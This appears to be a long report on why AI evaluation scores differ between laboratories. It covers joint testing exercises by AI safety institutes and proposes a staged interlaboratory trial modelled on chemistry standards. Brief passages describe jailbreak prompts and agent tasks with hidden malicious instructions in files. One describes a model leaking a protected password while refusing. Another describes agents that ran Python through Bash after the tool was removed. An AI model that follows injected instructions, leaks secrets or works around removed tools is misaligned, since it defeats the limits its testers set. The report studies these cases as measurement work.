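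A change in the calculation can alter the published figure even when the tasks and results are the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model that turns task results into a time horizon. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

### The service that runs the model

Most laboratories test a model by sending each prompt over the internet to a company that runs it. For an open model, they can often choose among several companies. When Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond and changed only the company, the scores differed for every model.

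Many of the differences came from faults in the service. Some companies cut replies short or rejected requests when traffic was heavy. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort never reached the company running the model, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Epoch AI counted a failed request as a wrong answer after three retries, which it does not normally do for its published scores. Its experiment therefore overstates the error that a careful laboratory would make.

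The interface a laboratory uses to connect to an AI service can also change the score. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one that many companies share. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

A company may also change a model without changing its name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replaced a model's weights without notice, and that services which pass requests on to other companies could supply versions with different quantisation. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can make a model slightly worse. Laboratories that test a reference model through such a service a month apart could therefore be testing different models.

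### Which features matter most?

The table below orders the features roughly by the largest measured effect of changing each one. It leaves out the version of the test because METR's figures are percentages of a time horizon, not points on a score.

| Feature | Larger effects (points) | Smaller effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | 28 on GAIA, 11–15 on SWE-bench Verified | Under 1 for two scaffolds on combined safety tests |
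| Service and interface | 23 on tau-bench | Up to 3 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Grader | 22 from the fallback rule on MMAD | 1.2 on average from changing the grading model |
| Form of the answer | 20 on sycophancy | 5 on social bias |
| Attempts | 17 on Humanity's Last Exam | 6 on FrontierMath |
| Token budget | 12 on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam | 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro |
| Prompt wording | 7 from asking for an explanation | No significant effect on GPQA-Diamond |
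| Computing resources | 6 on Terminal-Bench | 1.5 on SWE-bench |
| Temperature | No separate figure | No significant effect on GPQA-Diamond |

The ranking is uncertain because the figures come from different tests and models, and because extreme cases attract attention. The scaffold's high rank has the best support, since several groups found differences of more than ten points. The 23 points for the interface come from one developer's report about its own service, and the 22 for the grader depend on models that often fail to give a clear answer. Epoch AI ranks the company running the model first, especially for open models, and ranks the scaffold first among the choices a tester controls.

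For a simple test with clear answers, all these effects may be small. Epoch AI compared its GPQA-Diamond scores for leading models with those the developers reported and found no significant differences, though a test of 198 questions could easily miss a gap of a few points. The agreement had been worse in 2024, when Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI could not trace the cause, because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature.

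Published reports still leave out much of what a reader would need. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined eight papers that introduced tests for agents. None gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment. Most stated the temperature, which seems to matter little, but the token limit for each task and the date of the run were usually missing. The audit is small, and only one person did the scoring.

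Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found similar gaps in a much larger collection of academic papers. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Without that date, nobody can tell which version of a changing service the researchers used. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was on.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores, about ten points apart, for the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the test's code, they still did not know which score to cite.

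## What have joint tests of the same AI model shown so far?

Joint tests have shown that careful laboratories can get different scores from the same model on the same test, and can sometimes trace the cause by comparing their records. Most of the evidence comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies formed in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have reported three joint exercises. Only the first report gives scores from several laboratories side by side, and no exercise has yet compared protocols as systematically as Ward compared gauges at Calne.

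### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. All three ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. Each team recorded its settings, and the teams' experts met weekly.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model first scored 89.9% on GSM8K in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. All three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples. The teams then shared their code and read the model's replies together. They traced the gap to differences in how their programs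 extracted the final answer and in the limit on reply length. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

GSM8K's standard test has 1,319 questions, so the correction raised the number of correct answers by about 83. The model appeared to fail 10.1% of the questions in Singapore's first run and 3.8% after the correction. More than three-fifths of the apparent failures in the first run therefore came from the procedure.

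The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one. The published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points match the standard errors for a test of this length, so the gap is about two standard errors of the difference if the runs were independent. Because both teams used the same questions, the uncertainty is probably smaller, and the gap may well reflect a difference in procedure. The British team apparently used different worked examples.

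The teams looked for a fault because their scores disagreed, so they could have missed an error that all three shared. The close match after debugging also doesn't show how well the teams would agree on a new test, because they achieved that match by reading one another's code.

On SQuAD2.0 the teams wrote their prompts differently on purpose, to see how much it mattered.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
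|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

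If the reference answer is "Calne" and the model replies "in Calne, Wiltshire", recall is 1 but precision is one third, so an answer that most people would accept gets an F1 score of 0.5. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible could raise its score without improving its reading. The American team's detailed instructions may have worked partly in this way.

The British and Singaporean set-ups differed mainly in the four worked examples, which suggests that the examples added about four points. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, but the American team had added both step-by-step reasoning and detailed instructions. Testing each addition separately would have shown how much it contributed.

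The members concluded that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". They discussed registering methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results. They did not choose a standard prompt, and noted that how much work to put into a prompt depends on the purpose of the test. The institutes also tried two programs for running evaluations, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, but did not publish separate scores for each.

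Only the American institute ran a third test, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated what the model could do in the other languages.

### One protocol in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, extended this work on languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), on prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). The members produced more than 6,000 translations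 of the 699 English prompts.

On average across the languages, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%.

Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This part of the exercise was the most like moving Ward's gauges to Stratfield Turgis. Vij and colleagues do not compare the repeat scores with Singapore's, so readers cannot tell how closely the laboratories agreed.

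Comparing languages is harder than comparing gauge widths, because changing the language also changes the wording of the prompt and who judges the reply. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much less suspicious. Another prompt asked for help using *The Waste Land* without permission. The Canadian annotator who judged the Cantonese replies pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was no longer harmful there.

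Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' replies. But a translation that changed a prompt's meaning would also produce a different reply, so translation could still be a cause.

A second strand tested hacking skills. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that the members agreed on the prompts and settings in advance, and that the British institute then ran everything in Inspect. It gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task, with a temperature of 1 and a limit of 100 messages. The members found that this saved time compared with November, when they had to reconcile their methods afterwards. The saving is believable, but the strand could not measure reproducibility because only one laboratory ran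 the test.

### Model graders and human judges

In the second exercise, a language model graded every reply, and people then checked its grades. The model and the people disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

These rates do not show which way the grader erred. The Japanese team published fuller counts for one set of prompts, with 400 replies from each model.

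| Verdict on the reply | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable to people and to the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable to people only | 40 | 19 |
| Unacceptable to the grader only | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable to both | 319 | 370 |

The grader missed half of Model 1's unacceptable replies and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's, even though its overall disagreement with people was only 10% for Model 1 and just under 5% for Model 2. It also understated the difference between the models. People found 20.3% of Model 1's replies and 7.5% of Model 2's unacceptable, a gap of 12.8 points, while the grader found 10.3% and 2.8% unacceptable, a gap of 7.5 points.

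A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the judges gave each verdict as often as they actually did, but at random. For Model 1, p is 0.90 and c is 0.74, so kappa is 0.62. For Model 2, p is higher, at 0.95, but kappa is only 0.52, because two judges who accept nearly everything will usually agree by chance.

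The first figure is close to the average kappa of 0.64 in *IndicSafe* (2026), a larger study in which 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's safety verdicts on 3,000 replies, mostly in South Asian languages. The comparison is loose because *IndicSafe* used four possible verdicts instead of two.

Many of the grader's mistakes came from accepting a reply because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful help. In a French test, a model was instructed not to reveal the password "Delta012". When a user asked for it, the model refused but added that the password was not "Delta012", and the grader judged that the secret was safe.

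Human judgements were an imperfect reference too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Japan's team noted that annotators could see the grader's verdict and the name of the model, which may have drawn their judgements towards the grader's and exaggerated the agreement.

For the third exercise, the organisers moved the graders' verdicts to a separate sheet and used two model graders, this time to judge everything an agent did during a task. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one grader disagreed with people in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%. These rates are higher than in February, but the models, the tasks and the visibility of the verdicts had all changed, so the rise cannot be attributed to agents alone.

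In most languages, the graders were again more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a malicious request, then stopped to ask for more details. People failed the agent for starting, while some graders passed it because it had not finished.

### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, had the same nine participants. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report its two strands in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the first, Singapore ran two models through a simple scaffold on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The members translated the tasks and the simulated tools from English into eight other languages.

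The table shows how often human annotators judged that each agent had behaved safely. The Japanese and Mandarin figures are averages across task types, and the Telugu figures are approximate.

| Language | Model A passed (%) | Model B passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| Japanese | 52 | 25 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 |
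| Mandarin | 39 | 27 |
| Telugu | 33 | 14 |

Three teams report different figures for one cell of this table, Model A's English score in Singapore's run. The Canadian team gives 57.1%, the Korean team 59.5% and the French team 60%. They presumably left out different tasks or judged some of them differently.

What counts as a pass also varies between tasks. In 93 of the 156, the user asks for something malicious and the agent should refuse. In 38, the request is innocent but a file or web page contains a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent should ignore while doing the task. In the other 25, the request is innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. An agent that refused everything would be useless, but it would pass the 93 and fail the other 63, scoring 60%, which is higher than any figure in the table. The French team recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

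Lack of skill can also look like safety. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

The Korean team compared the verdicts on 239 pairs of English and Korean runs. Agents passed in both languages in 62 pairs, only in English in 50, only in Korean in 9, and in neither in 118. The English pass rate was therefore 17 points higher, with a paired standard error of 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The models' safeguards may be weaker in Korean, but the translation and the annotators could also have contributed.

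### One setting at a time

The cybersecurity part of the third exercise came closest to Ward's design. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They first ran a shared baseline with ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Baseline | Alternatives | Effect on success |
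|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures, with little change for Model F |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Standard | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | None that was statistically clear |
| Tools | Bash and Python | One of the two missing | None that was statistically clear |

As with gauge widths, the findings of no difference are useful. Doubling the token limit barely improved Model E's results on Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, because it used the extra tokens to repeat itself. AISI later found that larger token budgets greatly improved newer models' results on hacking tasks, so a limit chosen from this trial would soon have been out of date.

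The test of tools was weaker than it looks because the agents could still use Python after the laboratories removed their Python tool. The language was still installed on the machine, and the agents soon learned to run it through Bash, a program for typing commands. The evidence on prompts is mixed. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% with the standard prompt to about 62% and 63% with the other two. An analysis of all the results combined found no significant effect, but with so few tasks it could have missed a difference of a few points.

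The published accounts contradict each other on temperature. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues report that Model E got worse as the temperature rose, but in their summary they say it was Model F, as does UK AISI in its own. The detailed analysis is more likely to be right, since it shows Model E's average score on Intercode falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Even so, the two models can't be compared directly, because other settings restricted only Model F to the likelier words at every step, which would have softened the effect of a high temperature.

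Korea tested temperature separately with Model A on the fraud and leak tasks. It tried every setting from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference. The effect of temperature evidently depends on the model, the task or the other settings, so one trial would not establish it for all evaluations.

The cybersecurity strand also tested how many attempts a laboratory needs. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were little better than five. A protocol could therefore specify five attempts instead of ten, which would halve the cost of the test.

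Seah and colleagues do not give scores by laboratory. The baseline scores would have been the most useful for standardisation, because all three laboratories were supposed to have the same set-up and any difference beyond chance would have measured reproducibility. The laboratories also divided the settings among themselves. If one of them ran all the high-temperature tests and the analysts compared these with a baseline from all three, the apparent effect of temperature would include any difference between that laboratory and the others.

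The laboratories found faults in the tests by reading the agents' transcripts. Comparing scores would not have revealed these faults, because every laboratory that used the same files would have got the same low scores. One Intercode prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. Another task needed a file from the internet that the agents' machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's.

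### Companies testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of joint test in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its own internal safety evaluations on models the other had already released, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Exchanging models was a valuable check on them, because an outside tester may notice faults that a model's own developer has missed. But the companies did not exchange their tests. If Anthropic's evaluation made an OpenAI model look unsafe, OpenAI did not repeat that evaluation to check whether Anthropic's procedure had contributed to the result.

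*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a more recent project at Google DeepMind, a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. This could make it easier for organisations to share a test without exposing it, but it does not address the problem of getting their scores to agree.

### Measured against Calne

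The table compares each joint test with the trial at Calne on three points.

| Joint test | Several laboratories ran one test on one model | One feature varied at a time | Results used to choose a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Yes | Only partly, on SQuAD2.0 | No |
| February 2025, languages | Partly, in Japanese and Mandarin | No | No |
| February 2025, hacking | No | Language only | No |
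| July 2025, fraud and leaks | No | Temperature, in Korea's extra runs | No |
| July 2025, hacking | Yes, but without separate scores | Yes | No, but they led to general advice |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | No | No | No |

The November 2024 exercise and the hacking strand of July 2025 tested evaluation methods, while the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic tested models. The multilingual work is harder to classify. Its organisers said their main aim was to improve methods, and the checks on graders served that aim, but most of the design compared models across languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the central question of the February exercise as whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

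The members carried lessons from one exercise to the next, such as agreeing on prompts in advance and using two graders. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network also completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

One recommendation from the July 2025 exercise was to try several settings on a few tasks and then use the best ones for each model. This is reasonable for a capability evaluation, but two laboratories that follow the advice separately may settle on different temperatures for the same model and report different scores. To prevent this, a fixed protocol would have to specify which settings to try, on which tasks, and how to choose the best ones.

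## How would a staged trial of an AI evaluation work?

In a staged trial, a draft protocol would go through increasingly hard tests before anyone adopted it, and would be revised whenever it failed one. The design below is a proposal, but most of its parts come from methods that chemists, standards bodies and meteorologists already use. For example, CIPAC, an international body for pesticide analysis, runs a pilot trial of a new method and assesses the results before it recruits laboratories for the full study.

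| Stage | Purpose | Output | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Decide what the score should measure and how people will use it | A written definition, and the largest gap between laboratories that users can tolerate | Two outsiders apply the definition to 100 finished attempts and agree on at least 95 |
| 2. Screen | Find which features of the procedure change the score, in one laboratory | A draft protocol that fixes those features | No feature left open moves the score by more than a fifth of the tolerable gap |
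| 3. Compare | Measure how closely several laboratories agree on the same reference models | Estimates of repeatability and reproducibility | Differences between laboratories stay within the tolerable gap, even on a cautious estimate |
| 4. Stretch | Repeat the comparison under harder conditions | A statement of where the protocol works | The laboratories still agree, and their scores match an independent check |
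| 5. Adopt | Replace the old evaluation and watch the new one for drift | A joined record and a timetable of rechecks | A failed recheck sends the protocol back to stage 2 or 3 |

The numerical thresholds are only suggestions. The organisers should publish their own before they see any scores, because afterwards they would be tempted to choose a threshold that the protocol had already met.

### Stage 1: define the quantity

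Suppose several laboratories want a shared evaluation of software repair with 500 tasks. "How good is the model at repairing software?" is too vague to measure, so they might measure the percentage of tasks in which the model repairs the software at the first attempt, without human help and within a stated budget. A repair would count if it passed the project's tests. A laboratory that allowed more attempts and a bigger budget, to find the most a model could do, would be measuring something different.

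The definition has to cover some questions that no experiment can answer, such as whether a refusal counts as a failure. The organisers could settle these by a vote, as Symons did with the question of which date to assign to a 9 a.m. reading.

The tolerable gap between laboratories' scores for the same model depends on what people use the scores for. If buyers want to distinguish models that differ by five points, and a different laboratory tests each model, the gap must be smaller than five points. A regulator who only wants to know whether a model scores above or below 20% could tolerate a much larger gap if the model scores 60%.

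The form of the result affects which statistics a trial can use. The standard method for studies between laboratories, which ISO revised in 2025, applies to a single value on a continuous scale, though that value may be calculated from many observations. A percentage of 500 tasks fits this description reasonably well, but a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on a whole model does not and would need different statistics. Percentages close to 0 or 100 are also awkward, because the method assumes that results are roughly normally distributed.

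### Stage 2: screen seven features in eight runs

Testing every combination of features soon takes too many runs. Seven features with two settings each give 128 combinations. The American statistician W. J. Youden found a way to screen seven features in eight runs. Chemists call this a ruggedness test, because a rugged method gives nearly the same result when laboratories depart from it slightly. The European Union (2022) included Youden's test in rules on residue testing that date from 2002.

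In Youden's design, a capital letter stands for one setting of a feature and a small letter for the other. This version uses some of the features that laboratories have found to matter, and the scores are invented.

| Run | Scaffold | Token budget | Prompt | Temperature | Grader | Service | Memory | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | 68 |
| 2 | A | B | c | D | e | f | g | 68 |
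| 3 | A | b | C | d | E | f | g | 60 |
| 4 | A | b | c | d | e | F | G | 60 |
| 5 | a | B | C | d | e | F | g | 60 |
| 6 | a | B | c | d | E | f | G | 60 |
| 7 | a | b | C | D | e | f | G | 60 |
| 8 | a | b | c | D | E | F | g | 60 |

The laboratory estimates the effect of the prompt by subtracting the average of the four runs with c from the average of the four runs with C. In each group, every other feature has its capital setting twice and its small setting twice, so the separate effects of those features cancel. In this example both averages are 62, so the prompt has no effect.

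Every run contributes to every estimate, which makes the design efficient. If a single run has a random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two averages of four runs has a standard error of

σ × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.71σ

A laboratory could instead make one baseline run and seven more that each change one feature. That also takes eight runs, but each comparison uses only two of them, so its standard error is 1.41σ. To match Youden's precision, the laboratory would have to run each of the eight settings four times, for 32 runs in total.

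ASTM's *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2021) recommends setting the two settings of a feature about as far apart as the most extreme ones that qualified laboratories would choose, and doing the runs in random order in case something changes over time. It adds that a laboratory with only six features to test can leave the seventh column without a feature. Any effect there comes from chance or from interactions between the other features, so it gives an idea of the noise.

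### When features interact

The design makes this saving at the risk of mistaking an interaction for the effect of a single feature. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. In the invented scores, the only effect is a single interaction. The larger budget B adds eight points with scaffold A, which plans its work, and none with scaffold a.

The calculation gives the scaffold and the budget an effect of four points each. That is misleading, because the real effect of the budget is either eight points or nothing. It also gives four points for temperature, which has no effect. Runs 1 and 2 benefit from the combination of A and B, and both happen to use temperature D. The eight scores alone cannot reveal the mistake, because a real four-point effect of temperature would produce the same scores.

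Eight more runs, with every setting reversed, can separate the two. In the reversed runs, the combination of A and B occurs only with temperature d, so the apparent effect of temperature changes from +4 to −4. The two estimates average to zero, which is the correct value. The estimated effects of the scaffold and the budget correctly remain +4, because each changes the score by four points when averaged over both settings of the other.

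ASTM gives a real example from acidity measurements, using an equivalent table. In the first eight runs, the depth of the electrode seemed to raise the result by 26.8 thousandths of a pH unit. In the eight reversed runs, it seemed to lower the result by 15.5. The average effect was only 5.6, so the depth probably had little effect of its own. ASTM suspected an interaction between two added salts, potassium chloride and sodium nitrate, which both had large effects, but said only further experiments could confirm it.

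Further experiments are necessary because the reversed runs still leave interactions mixed with one another. In the AI example, an interaction between scaffold and budget can't be distinguished from one between prompt and memory or one between grader and service. The first is the most likely, because scaffold and budget have large effects of their own, and such features are the ones that usually interact. Four runs, with both scaffolds at both budgets and everything else fixed, would test it directly.

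Interactions are likely enough in an AI evaluation that the laboratory should plan all 16 runs from the start. It should repeat them on at least two models, for a total of at least 32 runs, because a setting may matter for one model and not another, as temperature did in the institutes' joint hacking tests of July 2025. If a single run has a standard deviation of one point, 16 runs on one model estimate each effect with a standard error of half a point. An effect of one point, a fifth of the tolerable five-point gap, would then be only just detectable.

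The protocol should fix any feature that proves important, or limit it to a range that further runs have shown to be harmless. After Anthropic's experiment, for example, a protocol could allow up to three times the recommended computing resources. The protocol can leave a feature unspecified if it makes no difference.

### Models that every laboratory tests

Stages 2 and 3 need reference models, whose weights never change. An open model is the obvious choice, because every laboratory can download the same weights. Each can then check that its copy is identical by using a checksum, a short code computed from the files. The protocol must specify the number format in which laboratories run the weights, since a version compressed to a less precise format is in effect a different model.

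A trial of an AI evaluation needs more than one model. In *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies*, Horwitz (1995) asks chemists to use at least five materials, or three if the method has to work at only one level. He also asks them to check the method at the top and bottom of the range where people will use it. A good set of models for an AI evaluation would range from one that solves few of the tasks to one that solves most of them, and would include models from several developers.

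The range matters because the noise depends on the score. If each of 500 tasks had the same chance of success, the standard deviation of a run's score would be 2.2 points for a model that scores 50% and 1.0 points for a model that scores 95%. A trial that used only the stronger model would make the protocol look more precise than it is for most other models.

The laboratories must also decide who runs the reference models. If they all use one shared service, any disagreement must come from something else, such as the scaffold or the grader. But the trial would then not show differences between services, which would reappear when the laboratories tested other models as usual. For the main comparison, each laboratory should therefore run the weights as it normally would. They could also run one reference model on a shared service to help trace any disagreement.

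A reference model keeps the thing being measured the same, but nobody knows its true score. In chemistry, a laboratory can buy a certified reference material, which contains a known amount of a substance. The European Union accepted a claim about trueness only if it was based on such a material. When none existed, it told laboratories to add a known amount of the substance to a clean sample and calculate the percentage that the method recovered.

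AI laboratories could borrow that second idea by replacing the model with a simple program that submits recorded repairs for 300 of the 500 expert-checked tasks and faulty repairs for the rest. The correct score is then 60%. If a laboratory's grader accepts only 285 of the 300 good repairs, the recovery is 95%, and the laboratory knows it has a fault without consulting anyone else. The test covers only grading and record-keeping, since no model is involved, but it can expose a grading error that every laboratory shares.

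### Stage 3: several laboratories, one protocol

Stage 3 has to test the method rather than the teams, so every team must follow one written protocol. Chemists distinguish this kind of study from one that tests laboratories, in which participants may use their own methods. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, warns that people confuse studies with different purposes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes' test of Llama-3.1 in November 2024 was closer to a study of laboratories, because each team had made some choices of its own.

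In ISO's basic design, every laboratory measures the same set of materials the same number of times. Each repeat must be independent, as if it were a test of new material. For an AI evaluation, that means rerunning the whole evaluation without reusing saved replies. ISO also suggests considering practice runs on separate material, which for AI laboratories could be tasks outside the 500.

The analysis splits the variation in the scores into two parts:

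s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r² is the variance within laboratories, which measures repeatability, and s_L² is the variance between laboratories. Their sum, s_R², measures reproducibility. *Metric Hub* (2026) lists s_R² as a measure of data quality in medical AI.

In an invented example, four laboratories run the same evaluation three times on one reference model.

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance |
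|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 62 | 61 | 61 | 1 |
| Q | 66 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 1 |
| R | 55 | 57 | 56 | 56 | 1 |
| S | 63 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 1 |

The variance within every laboratory is 1, so s_r² = 1. The four averages have a mean of 61.5 and a variance of 20.33. Not all of that comes from real differences between laboratories, because an average of three runs still varies by chance, with a variance of s_r²/3. Subtracting this gives

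s_L² = 20.33 − 1/3 = 20

and s_R² is therefore 21. The standard deviation s_R is √21, or about 4.6 points. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, Horwitz says to set s_L² to zero.)

The most useful result for a reader is the reproducibility limit, 2.8 × s_R. If two laboratories each test the same model once, their scores should differ by less than this limit in about 95% of cases. The factor 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% and √2 allows for error in both scores. The limit in this example is 12.8 points, so the draft protocol fails if users can tolerate a difference of only five points.

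Extra runs would not solve the problem, because almost all the variation comes from differences between the laboratories. If every laboratory reported the average of three runs, the limit would fall only from 12.8 to 12.6.

Suppose the laboratories compare their records and find that they had interpreted the instructions on the token budget and the grader differently. They rewrite both instructions and repeat the trial. The averages become 61, 62, 60 and 61, and the variance within each laboratory is still 1.

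| | First round | After fixing budget and grader |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within laboratories, s_r² | 1 | 1 |
| Variance between laboratories, s_L² | 20 | 0.33 |
| Reproducibility standard deviation, s_R | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Reproducibility limit (points) | 12.8 | 3.2 |

The limit is now well below five points. Averaging three runs is now worthwhile too, because it would lower the limit to 2.3. The laboratories changed both the budget and the grader in the second round, so that round does not show which one caused the trouble, but the runs from stage 2 should help to answer that.

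The laboratories should submit their scores before seeing anyone else's and investigate the differences only afterwards, because agreement reached by debugging together is weak evidence that the written protocol works. A second round would be more convincing with a new group of laboratories.

### Why four laboratories are too few

The four laboratories made 12 runs in each round, but s_L² depends on how much their four averages differ, and four averages give little information about the spread in a larger population of laboratories. If another laboratory had taken R's place, the first estimate could easily have been half or twice as large. More runs in each laboratory would make the four averages more precise but would not increase their number.

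*Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty. The table applies two of them to the invented example, supposing that larger groups of laboratories had produced the same variances. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

| Number of laboratories | Range for s_L² in the first round (estimate 20) | Range for the limit in the second round (estimate 3.2 points) |
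|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 to 282 | 2.2 to 6.0 |
| 5 | 7 to 168 | 2.3 to 5.4 |
| 8 | 9 to 84 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| 20 | 11 to 43 | 2.7 to 4.0 |

With four laboratories, the first round's value of s_L² is uncertain by a factor of nearly fifty. But even the lowest plausible value, 6, gives a reproducibility limit of about 7.4 points, so the organisers could safely reject the draft. The second round is harder to judge, because its estimated limit of 3.2 points passes but the true limit could be as high as 6.0, which would fail. A trial with four laboratories can therefore be large enough to reject a bad protocol, yet may be too small to approve a good one. With eight laboratories, the top of the second round's range falls to 4.7 points, which would still pass.

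Horwitz also requires eight laboratories, with an absolute minimum of five when the equipment is very expensive or the work needs specialised laboratories. His rule on outliers is another argument against four. Analysts may discard no more than two laboratories in nine, or 22%. One in four is 25%, so a group of four could not discard any outlier and would have to find out what had gone wrong. Horwitz prefers that anyway, because a laboratory with a suspicious result can often find its mistake if asked promptly.

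Few organisations may be able to run a demanding evaluation of AI agents. However, ISO defines a laboratory as a combination of operator, equipment and test site, so one organisation could count as two laboratories if it had two teams with independent set-ups. Each team would have to follow the written protocol and install everything itself. Even then, shared habits might make their results agree too closely. ISO (2023) also describes more elaborate designs that can reduce the minimum number of laboratories.

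If eight laboratories each test five reference models three times, the trial takes 120 runs, or 60,000 attempts at a task, so screening should come first. ASTM's *Ruggedness Testing* warns that without it, the participants in a costly study may not know which variables directly affect their results. In the invented example, 32 runs in one laboratory might have shown that the budget and the grader needed stricter instructions, and so made the first round unnecessary.

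### Stage 4: from the laboratory to the field

The laboratories will have tuned the AI protocol to one set of tasks and models, so it also needs testing under harder conditions, as the rain gauges were tested at windy Hawsker. Those conditions could include a newer and stronger model, new tasks written to the same specification, a second language, or laboratories that had no part in writing the protocol.

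The European Union made a similar distinction in its rules for chemists. The eight-run test covered minor changes, such as a slightly different temperature or a new batch of solvent. If a major change, such as a different animal species, had a significant effect, laboratories had to measure the method's performance again. For an AI evaluation, a new language or a new family of models would be a major change. If the protocol works in English but not in Japanese, the organisers can still adopt it for English and say so.

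AI laboratories can change one condition at a time when runs are cheap. When runs are expensive, it makes sense to change several at once and test them separately only if the laboratories' results stop agreeing.

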